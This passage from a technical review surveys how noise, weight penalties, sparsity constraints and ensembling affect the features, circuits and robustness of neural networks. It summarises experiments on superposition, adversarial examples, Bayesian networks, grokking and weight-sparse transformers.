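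Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, either as raw pixels or as 256 numbers per image from a previously trained network. With 10,000 hidden neurons, the networks had about 61 million weights for raw pixels and 5 million for the 256 numbers. Sparsity also appeared on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and photographs of house numbers, and with 100 to 100,000 hidden neurons. It did not appear with sigmoid or tanh neurons, which fits the theory because their output levels off at both ends of its range, not just one. On raw CIFAR-10 pixels, many neurons learned to detect edges or small spots, much as cells in the eye and visual cortex do.

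Bricken and colleagues also tested a language model, a three-block GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia articles, with noise added before each fully connected part. After removing the noise, they measured the following shares of active neurons.

| Network | Noise $\sigma$ | Active, trained without noise | Active, trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, classifying CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 66% | 55% |
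| One hidden layer, classifying CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 66% | 45% |
| Small GPT-2, first block | 3 | 17% | 6% |
| Small GPT-2, second block | 3 | 18% | 2% |
| Small GPT-2, third block | 3 | 30% | 13% |

The classifier's accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.3% at both noise levels, and the language model lost significant performance only at the highest noise level, 8. But the image network AlexNet's accuracy on new images fell from 82% to about 62% and did not recover after the noise ended, although the network again fitted the training images perfectly. Many of its neurons had also stopped responding to any input, which lowers the share of active neurons without making the remaining ones more selective.

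A layer in which 2% of the neurons are active at a time can still have a different feature for every neuron, so sparser activity does not mean fewer features. Superposition also works best when features rarely occur together. Bricken and colleagues suggest that noise might reduce the number of polysemantic neurons, but they did not measure this. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes earlier work suggesting that noise, weight penalties and random starting weights can instead each push several features onto one neuron early in training, and that further training then reinforces the overlap.

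### Cleaner features in a bilinear network

A network can reduce the effect of fixed-size noise in a hidden layer by making that layer's activations larger. In a ReLU network, multiplying a layer's activations by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged but reduces that layer's term in $R$ by a factor of 100. When Bricken and colleagues injected noise deeper into a three-layer network, the weights and biases before the noise became very large, so the noise had little effect.

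Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, avoided the problem by scaling the noise to the activations. At every layer, its standard deviation was a third of that of the layer's input. They used bilinear networks, in which each layer multiplies two linear functions of its input. The score for a digit can then be written exactly as

$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i\cdot x)^2$$

where each $v_i$ is a feature and $\lambda_i$ is its importance. Researchers can calculate both directly from the weights, without training a sparse autoencoder, and display each feature as an image.

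The main test used a one-layer network, with a width of 300 and roughly 400,000 weights, to classify handwritten digits. Without noise, the features looked speckled and had large values near the edges of the image, where pixels are almost always blank. With noise, those large values disappeared and the features looked more like strokes or whole digits. Accuracy on new images rose from 98.05% to 98.34%.

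The change at the edges fits the gradient penalty well. A large weight on a pixel that is always blank has no effect on the ordinary training loss, but it increases the loss once noise makes that pixel fluctuate. Here noise clearly removed a fragile response that the task did not need. The example doesn't involve complex concepts, because a one-layer bilinear network can only combine pixels in pairs.

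The accuracy gain is less convincing. On the usual 10,000 test images it would mean 29 fewer errors, some of which could come from random variation between training runs. Adding weight decay made the features look even cleaner, but accuracy fell back to its level without noise or weight decay. Pearce and colleagues also judged the features by eye. Their result suggests that training with noise can lead to a more readable network among many that perform about equally well.

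### Why random noise misses some fragile features

A concept can be stable under random noise but brittle under a deliberately chosen change. An adversarial example is an input with a small change that causes a network to make an error, though a person would still classify the input correctly.

The difference comes from how small changes add up. Suppose a score depends equally on all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. Random noise of size $\varepsilon$ on each number mostly cancels out, so its typical effect is only about 55 times that of noise on one number, since 55 is roughly the square root of 3,072. If every number instead moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score, the total effect is 55 times larger than that of the random noise. Similarly, the average of ten inputs has a tenth of the noise penalty of a single input, but shifting all ten together by $\varepsilon$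 changes the average by as much as the same shift changes a single input.

In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples exploit non-robust features, which are patterns in the input that help predict the label but can be reversed by a small change. In one experiment, they altered images slightly so that a network put them in a wrong class, then labelled them with that class. A second network trained on these images classified ordinary images correctly, even though its training labels looked wrong to a person. The alterations must therefore have contained information that helps classify ordinary images.

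If that account is right, training may keep some fragile features because they help the network predict correctly. Noise removes them only when the extra error they cause under noise outweighs that help.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, interpret the same experiment differently, arguing that the alterations contain combinations of useful features that interfere with each other inside the network. Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others. Raising each of those 50 by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the first feature's measured value, although no single change is noticeable. Such combinations rarely occur in ordinary data, so training puts little pressure on the network to limit this interference.

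Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this mechanism in small linear networks whose features they knew. The most damaging input changes they found closely matched those predicted from the overlaps between features, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not the only possible cause. Fragility may therefore come from how a network packs its features together, in which case training with noise would not solve the problem by removing one fragile feature.

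### Do Bayesian networks resist attack?

In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) showed that Bayesian averaging can cancel fragile responses. Many attacks change an input using the gradient of the loss with respect to that input. They proved that, for a large enough network with unlimited data and an uninformative prior, this gradient averages to zero over the posterior at almost every data point.

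The proof relies on real data filling only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Most arrangements of pixels, for example, do not look like any digit. Within the region that the data occupy, every fully trained network has zero loss, so the gradient there is zero. The data don't determine how a network should respond outside that region. For each network whose loss rises in some direction away from the data, another fits the data equally well but has a loss that falls in that direction, so their gradients cancel when the networks are averaged.

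If the inputs have two variables and the second is always zero in the data, the network $y = x_1 + c\,x_2$ gives the same outputs on the data for every value of $c$. If the prior also treats $c$ and $-c$ alike, averaging these networks removes the fragile response to $x_2$ from the prediction, but each individual network with a nonzero $c$ still has it.

Practical networks don't fully meet these conditions. The data are limited, the posterior is approximate, and opposite responses cancel exactly only if they occupy equal volumes of weight space. The average also covers a limited number of networks. If a pixel's slope varies randomly around zero across networks, averaging 100 of them reduces it to about a tenth of its typical size, and an attack can add up the remaining slopes of hundreds of pixels.

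Carbone and colleagues nevertheless reported strong protection on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, in networks with up to about 1.8 million weights. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) also reported that Bayesian networks were more robust to attacks that don't use gradients.

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, re-examined the published code and traced the apparent protection to errors in the tests. Numerical problems had turned many of the gradients that guide the attacks into zeros. After the errors were corrected, accuracy on attacked MNIST images fell from the reported 97.0% to 2.2% for networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the closest practical method to exact inference, and from 93.8% to 0.07% for variational networks.

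They then trained new networks, using a four-layer convolutional network for the first two datasets below and ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, for CIFAR-10. Every network classified at least 92% of ordinary images correctly. The table gives their accuracy under attack.

| Training method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.6% | 6.7% | not tested |
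| Mean-field variational | 0.6% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| Dropout, left on for predictions | 0.5% | 5.4% | 4.2% |
| Ordinary training | 1.1% | 8.0% | 4.7% |

The Bayesian networks did no better than the ordinary ones. The attacks were of standard size, large enough to defeat almost any undefended network, so they could hide a small advantage. But Feng and colleagues also tried smaller attacks and found no significant difference.

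The networks' uncertainty was not a dependable warning either. Feng and colleagues scored how well it worked to discard the least certain predictions first, where 50 is no better than discarding at random and 87.5 is the best possible score. Under their strongest attack, the mean-field network scored 20 on MNIST and 25 on Fashion-MNIST, so it tended to be more confident about the attacked images than the ordinary ones. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network scored 60 and 41. Approximating the exact posterior more closely may help somewhat, but not enough to be useful.

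Feng and colleagues dispute the claim that the theorem describes real networks, not the theorem itself. The reported resistance to gradient-free attacks does not answer their objection, because a robust network must withstand every change of the allowed size, including those a weaker search would miss. Results from noise training need the same caution. Bricken and colleagues explicitly make no claim of adversarial robustness, because noise and sparse activity can also make gradients uninformative, which can lead standard tests to overstate a network's resistance.

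### Robust networks can have more features

Adversarial training does make networks more robust. It trains them on inputs deliberately changed to cause errors, which prepares them for worst-case changes rather than the typical ones Gaussian noise produces. Although it isn't an uncertainty-aware method, it can be used to test whether robust networks have fewer features.

If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce superposition. Gorton and Lewis found that it did in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 neurons. They also found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately for more robust versions of ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet photographs, and they take this as a sign of less superposition. The ResNet-18 result is indirect evidence, because activations that vary in fewer directions would also be easier to reconstruct.

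Bereska and colleagues found that the effect can go in either direction. They applied their measure of effective features to fully connected networks with 8 to 512 hidden units, convolutional networks with 8 to 64 filters, and ResNet-18 at a quarter to twice its normal width. The tasks came from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and some included only two, three or five of the ten classes.

When the networks had to tell only two classes apart, adversarial training increased the number of effective features, at most doubling it. With ten classes, the number fell by up to 60%, especially in early layers. The effect also depended on capacity; the narrowest one-layer networks lost features on every task, while the widest gained them even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the deepest layers rose up to fourfold.

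Bereska and colleagues propose that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attack, while one without it has to drop some features. This could reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, because distinguishing ImageNet's 1,000 classes is demanding for ResNet-18.

The explanation remains tentative. In three-class tasks, mild adversarial training often increased the number of features and stronger training reduced it, a pattern Bereska and colleagues cannot explain. The trend with width in ResNet-18 rests on only four widths. The statistical analysis also pools measurements on ordinary and attacked images from the same networks. These measurements are not independent, so the results are probably less certain than the reported significance levels suggest. But the increases are large enough to show that greater robustness does not always mean fewer features.

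The count does not show which features a network gained or lost. A network could replace every fragile feature with a robust one and keep the same total, or it could add robust features and keep all the fragile ones. Bereska and colleagues suggest training a single sparse autoencoder on both the standard and the robust version of a network, which would let researchers match features between the two versions and tell these cases apart.

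## What do weight penalties do to features and circuits?

Weight penalties discourage large weights instead of adding noise. The concepts a network learns are its internal features and its circuits, which are groups of connected neurons that together carry out one computation. When several features or circuits could do the same job, weight penalties make training favour the ones that need the least weight. Depending on the penalty and the network, this can spread a job over many features or leave only one.

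### Two copies of one feature

Suppose two input features always have the same value, and the output should equal that value. A linear model with weights $a$ and $b$ fits perfectly whenever $a+b=1$, so only the penalty distinguishes between the possible splits.

| Weights $a$ and $b$ | L2 cost, $a^2+b^2$ | L1 cost, $\lvert a\rvert+\lvert b\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.68 | 1 |
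| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |

An L2 penalty is smallest when the weight is split equally between two copies, which halves the penalty compared with using one copy. An L1 penalty is the same for every split, so the result depends on the starting weights and the details of training.

Real features are rarely exact copies. If the second feature always has half the value of the first, the weights with the smallest L2 penalty are 0.8 and 0.4, so the first feature supplies 80% of the output and the second 20%. L1 drops the second feature because that feature needs twice the weight to produce the same output. Both penalties favor the larger feature, even if it is larger only because of the units used to measure it. Neither penalty depends directly on how many inputs a feature combines, which may be why weight decay suppressed high-order interactions less selectively than dropout.

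The result changes when the network has to build the features itself. A hidden neuron with incoming weight $u$ and outgoing weight $v$ contributes $uv$ to the output. For a fixed contribution $uv=w$, the L2 penalty $u^2+v^2$ is smallest when the two weights are equal, which gives $2w$. Two neurons that contribute 0.5 each have a total penalty of 2, the same as one neuron that contributes 1. Like L1 with ready-made inputs, L2 now gives every split between equal copies the same penalty and drops a copy that needs more weight. Dropout, by contrast, favours spreading the contribution over several hidden neurons.

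### Weight decay and the number of features

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) tested how weight decay affects the number of features a network represents. Their network is much like the one Elhage and colleagues used to study superposition. It has to reproduce 1,000 features, some much more common than others, using 10 to 100 hidden neurons. This gives it roughly 11,000 to 101,000 parameters.

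The network reproduces a feature well when the length of the feature's direction is close to 1. A simple calculation shows why a penalty can remove features completely. Let $p$ be how often a feature occurs and $s$ the squared length of its direction. Ignoring interference, an L2 penalty of strength $\lambda$ gives the feature a total cost of

$$\tfrac{4}{3}\,p\,(1-s)^2 + \lambda s$$

where 4/3 is the average squared strength of an active feature in this model. The cost is lowest at $s = 1-3\lambda/8p$, or at $s=0$ if the feature occurs less often than $3\lambda/8$. With $\lambda=0.008$, for example, the network drops every feature that occurs in fewer than 0.3% of inputs.

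Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in their trained networks, although they don't give this calculation and their optimiser applies weight decay slightly differently. The lengths clustered near 0 and 1, and the frequent features tended to survive. With strong weight decay, the network represented about as many features as it had neurons. With less weight decay, it represented more, and the features overlapped.

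Liu and colleagues mainly used a negative weight penalty, which they call weight growth, to make the network represent nearly all the features. Weight growth does more than a weak penalty would, because it pushes the length of every feature's direction towards 1. The results for this extreme case therefore show what happens when training explicitly encourages the network to represent every feature.

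In networks with little superposition, the loss was close to 4/3 times the total frequency of the missing features. Networks of the same width with more superposition had a lower loss, despite the interference. In this model, then, weight decay reduces superposition by making the network drop rare features.

It is much less clear whether weight decay has this effect in large language models. Liu and colleagues examined four families of models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, treating each token (a word or part of a word) as a feature. They found strong superposition in the output matrix, which produces the models' predictions, and the loss fell with width almost as their theory predicts. But they did not train these models with different amounts of weight decay. They also note that language models reach strong superposition without weight growth, for reasons they did not study.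 Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) add in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that measuring the output matrix does not show what drives the loss in the rest of the network.

### Shared neurons in a network with room to spare

Rotating all the feature directions together leaves the L2 penalty unchanged, so L2 doesn't push features to line up with individual neurons. L1 favors this alignment, because a direction of length 1 has an L1 penalty of 1 if it lies along one neuron's axis, but 1.41 if it lies halfway between two. However, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that L1 can also make neurons polysemantic, meaning that one neuron represents several features, even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

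Their networks learn to reproduce inputs that contain one feature at a time, with an L1 penalty on the hidden activations. Training strengthens each connection in proportion to its size, while the penalty weakens all connections by the same fixed amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones disappear, until each feature depends on a single neuron, usually the one it happened to be most strongly connected to at the start.

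With $m$ neurons, any two features have a $1/m$ chance of starting with the same strongest neuron. If their weights have the same sign, they interfere and one of them loses the neuron. If the signs are opposite, one feature only pushes the other's output below zero, which the output's ReLU turns into zero. The shared neuron then causes no error, so training does not separate the features. This predicts about $n^2/4m$ shared neurons for $n$ features. For 256 features, that is 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 and still 4 in a layer of 4,096. Simulations with up to about a million weights agreed well with this prediction.

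Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can have the same effect. But like superposition, this sharing works only if the two features rarely occur together. Real data contain many features at once, so this sharing may be less common in practice than in the simulations.

### Why weight decay can favour a general rule

Some small networks first memorise their training examples and only much later answer new ones correctly. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". The standard example is modular addition, in which the network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113.

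*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes grokking to competition between a circuit that memorises and one that generalises. The generalising circuit takes longer to learn but is more efficient, meaning that it uses smaller weights to produce equally large logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities.

Once a network gets every training example right, it can still reduce its loss by producing larger logits, which make it more confident. Weight decay penalizes enlarging all the weights to do this, so training instead strengthens the circuit that produces larger logits for the same weight norm and weakens the less efficient one. The network's answers on the training examples stay the same, but its accuracy on new examples rises.

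Varma and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation in which two lookup tables compete to produce the output. One table is correct on all inputs, the other only on the training examples. Generalisation was delayed when the general table was both more efficient and slower to learn. When the general table was less efficient, it never dominated. When both tables were equally fast to learn, the general one dominated from the start.

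The less efficient circuit can shrink or disappear. In the simulation, making a circuit's output $w$ times larger multiplies the norm of its weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) by $w^{1/\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ corresponds roughly to the number of layers. Suppose the memorising circuit needs twice the norm of the general one for the same output. If $\kappa=1$, the total L2 penalty is lowest when the general circuit produces 80% of the output and the memorising circuit 20%. If $\kappa=2$, it is lowest when the general circuit produces all of it. The two cases differ in the same way as ready-made inputs and features that the network has to build.

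### The critical dataset size

Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of training data. A memorising circuit needs extra weight to store each new example, while a general rule already gives the right answer and needs none. Memorising should therefore take less weight than the general rule on very small datasets and more on large ones, with a critical size at which the two are equal.

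For example, suppose the general circuit needs 1,000 units of squared weight and memorising needs half a unit per example. The critical size is then 2,000 examples. Doubling the strength of weight decay doubles the penalty on both, so the critical size stays the same.

Varma and colleagues tested these predictions on one-layer versions of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They first measured the efficiency of each circuit separately. As the dataset grew, networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorise, needed larger weights to produce the same logits, while networks that used almost only the general rule did not. But efficiency varied widely between training runs, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some that used the general rule.

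In the next test, networks that had already learned the general rule continued training on only a subset of the same examples. If the subset was small enough, they went back to memorising, and their accuracy on new examples fell to almost zero. The change was sharp and occurred at nearly the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay. This "ungrokking" is the most convincing evidence for the theory, because Varma and colleagues predicted it in advance and it also appeared on other tasks. It also means that weight decay can remove a general concept the network has already learned, if so few training examples remain that memorising them takes smaller weights than the general rule does.

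Near the critical dataset size, a network might also use both circuits at once. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples and found at least six that settled at intermediate accuracy, including one at 83%. This is weaker evidence, because the theory allowed this outcome but didn't require it. Varma and colleagues suspect that many of these networks would have generalised fully with more training.

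### Is weight decay necessary?

Later work shows that networks can learn the general circuit without weight decay. Varma and colleagues had already acknowledged this, and suggested that gradient descent itself may similarly favour efficient circuits. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) describes networks that learned modular addition without weight decay while their weight norm rose. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) produced grokking with penalties that favour sparse or low-rank weights. They also found that the L2 norm often grows as a network without weight decay begins to generalise.

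Weight decay often seems necessary for grokking partly for numerical reasons. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that without regularisation, rounding errors in converting logits into probabilities prevent grokking. When they used a more numerically stable conversion, networks grokked without regularisation.

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, also used the stable conversion. Their one-layer transformers did not generalise when trained on 25% or less of all possible sums, and they interpret 25% as the critical size. But Varma and colleagues saw some networks generalise fully with 12% to 16% of the sums, sometimes after millions of passes through the data. Singh and colleagues stopped after at most 30,000 passes, so the 25% threshold probably reflects limited training time as well as the relative efficiency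 of the circuits.

Singh and colleagues trained networks to imitate the output probabilities of a network that had already grokked a similar task. These networks generalised from 20% of the data, even without weight decay and with rising weight norms. This shows that weight decay isn't necessary for generalisation, but it doesn't refute the argument about dataset size, because another network's probabilities contain more information than the correct answers alone.

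Researchers also disagree about whether networks grok only once their weights have shrunk to a particular size. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) supports the idea, reporting similar weight norms at the moment of grokking in five networks with different designs. Truong, Doan and colleagues tested it directly in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), using networks with roughly 77,000 to 103,000 weights. They recorded the norm at which a network grokked naturally, then trained copies while holding the norm between 0.85 and 1.15 times that value.

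The copies grokked at every norm in this range, but those with larger norms took longer. A 10% higher norm roughly doubles the time, according to the formula that Truong and colleagues fitted. These results are compatible with the efficiency theory, because a network can increase its logits even at a fixed total norm by moving weight from the memorising circuit to the more efficient one.

The result may not carry over to larger models. LayerNorm, a common step that rescales activations, changed the effect because it makes the size of the outputs depend less on the size of the weights. The delay also recurred only partly on a different task.

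Weight decay may matter more for keeping a solution that generalises than for finding one. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that networks trained for a long time without weight decay can lose their ability to generalise. With a little weight decay, accuracy on new examples stayed near its peak.

### Forcing most weights to zero

Penalties on the size of weights still leave a network with many small connections. A stricter approach limits the number of nonzero weights. If a network has two copies of the same feature, this limit favours using just one, since using both takes two connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) used such a limit to make language models easier to understand.

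The models were similar to GPT-2 and were trained on Python code. Most had eight layers and a width of 2,048, which in a standard layout gives about 400 million possible weights. After every training step, the procedure keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again, because the optimiser still computes updates for it. Training starts with all the weights and gradually reduces how many can be nonzero, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The procedure also keeps only about a quarter of the activations at each point in the network.

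To measure how easy the models were to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it, fixing all other neurons and channels at their average activation. They then counted the connections in the remaining circuit.

Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with the same loss on Python code. The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. In it, one neuron detects a quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double quotes. An attention head then copies the type of the opening mark to the end of the string. Removing the circuits severely harmed performance on the tasks.

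Part of the 16-fold reduction probably follows from the way Gao and colleagues measure size. Between ten neurons and the ten channels they read from, a dense model has 100 connections, however simple the computation, while a sparse model has fewer by design. The circuits they traced by hand are therefore important additional evidence, but they cover only three tasks, chosen because they looked simple. Even then, the parts of the circuit that counts nested brackets have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and Gao and colleagues think this circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance.

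Sparsity also reduces a model's capability. At a fixed total size, having fewer nonzero weights makes circuits smaller but raises the loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same both lowers the loss and makes circuits smaller, because the model can spread its connections over more neurons. But Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability.

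### Can people understand single weights?

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined individual weights without choosing a task first. They set one weight to zero, recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed, and asked a language model to describe what those places had in common. For a description to count as good, restoring the weight only where the description applied had to recover at least 75% of the weight's effect on the loss. Restoring the weight everywhere else could recover at most 25%, and the description could apply to at most half of the text.

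| Model | Nonzero weights that passed on the original text | Nonzero weights that passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on simple stories have the same architecture, so they give the fairest comparison. On new text, about six times as many weights passed in the sparse model as in the dense one. Some of this gap may arise because single weights in dense models usually have little effect, which makes any description harder to confirm. Even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights had no reliable description.

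These results show that sparsity makes concepts easier to find, but not that sparsity alone determines which concepts a model learns. Some evidence suggests that sparse and dense models learn similar ones. Gao and colleagues found that both do badly on mostly the same tokens. The bracket circuit averages its count over the whole text, so they predicted that a very long list would dilute the count and cause an error. It did, and long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. Removing connections from a model of fixed size raises its loss, so the model presumably loses something, but Gao and colleagues did not identify which concepts disappear.

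## Does averaging many networks remove concepts or keep more of them?

Averaging weakens a concept that only a few networks learned, but the average can still contain every concept any network learned. A concept all the networks share keeps its full strength, even if it is a shortcut. An ensemble therefore suppresses undesired concepts only to the extent that its members learn different ones.

In the arithmetic below, "concept" means an interactive concept. Elsewhere in this section, it means an input cue that a network uses to make predictions.

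### The arithmetic

Harsanyi's formula only adds and subtracts outputs, so averaging the outputs of $M$ networks also averages the effect of each concept:

$$I_{\text{ensemble}}(S) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} I_m(S)$$

If one of ten networks has a concept with an effect of 2 and the others lack it, its effect on the average is 0.2. If all ten have it with an effect of 2, its effect on the average is still 2. Effects that are positive in some networks and negative in others partly cancel.

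This is exact if the ensemble averages log-odds, but the standard method averages probabilities. Suppose that, for a question with two possible answers, networks with a concept give one answer a probability of 99.9% and networks without it give each answer 50%. The ensemble's log-odds are then as follows.

| Networks with the concept | Averaging log-odds | Averaging probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
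| 5 of 10 | 3.45 | 1.10 |
| 9 of 10 | 6.22 | 2.93 |
| 10 of 10 | 6.91 | 6.91 |

When the ensemble averages probabilities, a single network that gives the answers equal probability cuts the effect by more than half. The ensemble's top answer is still the same in every row, so a concept that only one member has can determine the answer if no other member favors a different one.

Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, tested a related method that averages the networks' weights instead of their outputs. They trained six copies of BERT-base, a language model with about 110 million weights, to classify film reviews, and taught each copy a different artificial shortcut. One copy, for example, learned to choose the label from the order of two special tokens. The averaged network scored near chance on tests of the six shortcuts, but did slightly better than the copies on ordinary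 reviews. When two copies shared one shortcut and each also had its own, averaging mostly preserved the shared shortcut and weakened the others.

Averaging weights can remove a concept more thoroughly than averaging outputs, because a network's output is not proportional to its weights. Zaman and colleagues chose different shortcuts for the networks, so their experiment shows what happens to concepts that networks don't share, but not how often ordinary training produces such concepts.

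### When each network learns only some of the useful cues

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) argue in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* that ensembles work because they hold more useful concepts than any single member. A photograph of a car usually shows wheels, headlights and windows, and any of these is enough to recognise it. A network that relies on wheels does well except when the car is photographed from the front.

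The simplest version of the model has two classes with two cues each. In 80% of images, both cues of the correct class appear at strength 1. The other 20% contain only one of the two, chosen at random. Every image also contains one cue of the wrong class at strength 0.1, much as a headlight can look a little like a cat's eye.

A network trained on these images first learns one cue per class, and its random starting weights determine which. It can then classify 90% of the training images, and those images almost stop contributing to the gradient. The remaining 10% are too few for it to learn the second cue, so it memorises them. It ends with 100% accuracy on the training images and 90% on new ones.

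The chance that ten such networks all learn the same cue for a given class is about 0.2%. Suppose half of them have learned the one cue that an image contains, and each network's score for a class is the strength of the cue it recognises. The correct class then gets an average score of 0.5, and the wrong class gets at most 0.1. Averaging halves the cue's effect, but the ensemble still classifies the image correctly.

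Distillation trains one network to match the ensemble's output probabilities, which can teach it both cues. The ensemble gives a wrong class a small score whenever either of that class's cues is faintly present. A network that has learned only one cue can't reproduce those scores, so it has to learn the other, even if it already classifies every training image correctly. For a two-layer convolutional network and data of this kind, Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the ensemble and the distilled network each make at most about a fiftieth as many errors as a single network.

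They also compared these methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using networks of several sizes.

| Method | Accuracy, about 1.5 million weights per network | Accuracy, about 36 million weights per network |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 76.4% | 81.5% |
| Average of ten networks | 81.1% | 84.7% |
| Several networks trained together as a sum | 73.2% (ten) | 81.8% (four) |
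| One network distilled from the ensemble | 79.0% | 83.8% |

Training the networks together as one model gives little or none of the benefit of an ensemble of the same size, so size alone doesn't explain the ensemble's gain. This fits the theory, because once one part of the joint model classifies an image correctly, training does little to make the other parts learn another cue.

In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li froze the early layers of a trained network and trained new networks on only an eighth of the channels those layers produce. For one of the smaller designs, this reduced the accuracy of single networks from 76.1% to 69.2%, but the ensemble's accuracy fell only from 79.6% to 78.2%. The channels must therefore contain a lot of overlapping information that an ensemble can combine. The result doesn't show which cues each network used.

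The theory assumes that a class's cues are about equally easy to learn, so chance determines which one each network learns. If one cue is much easier, every network may learn that one.

### How much do the members differ?

*Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) compared networks trained from different random starts with variations of a single trained network. The models ranged from small convolutional networks to ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights. The separately trained networks reached similar accuracy, but they disagreed about individual images more often than equally accurate variations of one network did.

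Separately trained networks differed more in their predictions than networks sampled around one solution, especially on unfamiliar inputs. Fort and colleagues showed photographs of house numbers to networks trained on CIFAR-10 and measured how far their predictions diverged. The divergence was 0.384 between separately trained networks, 0.155 between networks sampled in random directions around one solution, and 0.034 between networks made by adding independent Gaussian noise to each weight.

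Their explanation is that the loss has many separate low regions, called basins. Training from different starting points leads to different basins, as *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) also notes, whereas common Bayesian approximations sample around one solution. The independent Gaussian noise resembles a mean-field posterior, though Fort and colleagues estimated the size of the noise from the last steps of ordinary training instead of training a variational network. An ensemble should therefore combine a wider range of concepts than a mean-field network, but different predictions are only indirect evidence of different concepts.

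Grinwald, Bykov and colleagues (2022), in *Visualizing the Diversity of Representations Learned by Bayesian Neural Networks*, looked for the concepts more directly by generating, for each sampled network, an image that strongly activates a chosen output, such as "farm". They used a ResNet-50 trained on photographs of places and sampled ten networks by leaving dropout on at a rate of 5%. The images contained different mixtures of barns, tractors, crops and animals.

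Only four of the ten samples correctly classified one photograph of a farm with no animals in it. The generated images for most of the other six contained shapes that looked like sheep, horses or cows. When Grinwald and colleagues pasted a small sheep into the photograph, all ten classified it correctly. This is good evidence that the samples relied on different cues, although it covers only a few photographs.

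Dropout samples also produced more varied images than samples drawn around ten separately trained networks, which seems to contradict Fort and colleagues. But Grinwald and colleagues trained a separate similarity measure for each method, so the distances may not be comparable. Some of the variety may reflect damage from dropout, since at a dropout rate of 25%, accuracy fell by four percentage points and the images became less clear. Because every dropout sample is part of the same trained network, averaging them may only recombine cues that the full network already uses.

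Larger networks may also be more alike when trained separately. Grinwald and colleagues studied networks of about 5,000 to 37 million weights and found that wider networks trained from different starting weights produced more similar images. The accuracy gain from averaging was largest at about 376,000 weights and declined in larger networks. Allen-Zhu and Li's larger networks also gained less from averaging. If this trend continues, averaging very large networks would both remove and add fewer concepts.

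### Forcing networks to disagree

*Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) tested what happens when one cue is much easier to learn than the others. Each input combined four pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a CIFAR-10 photograph. During training, any one of the four was enough to predict the label, but in each test only one of them still predicted it. The networks were small, with two hidden layers. The table gives the accuracy of the best one on each test, where chance is 50%.

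| Training method | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 networks from different starts | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| With dropout | 98.7% | 54.8% | 52.9% | 54.9% |
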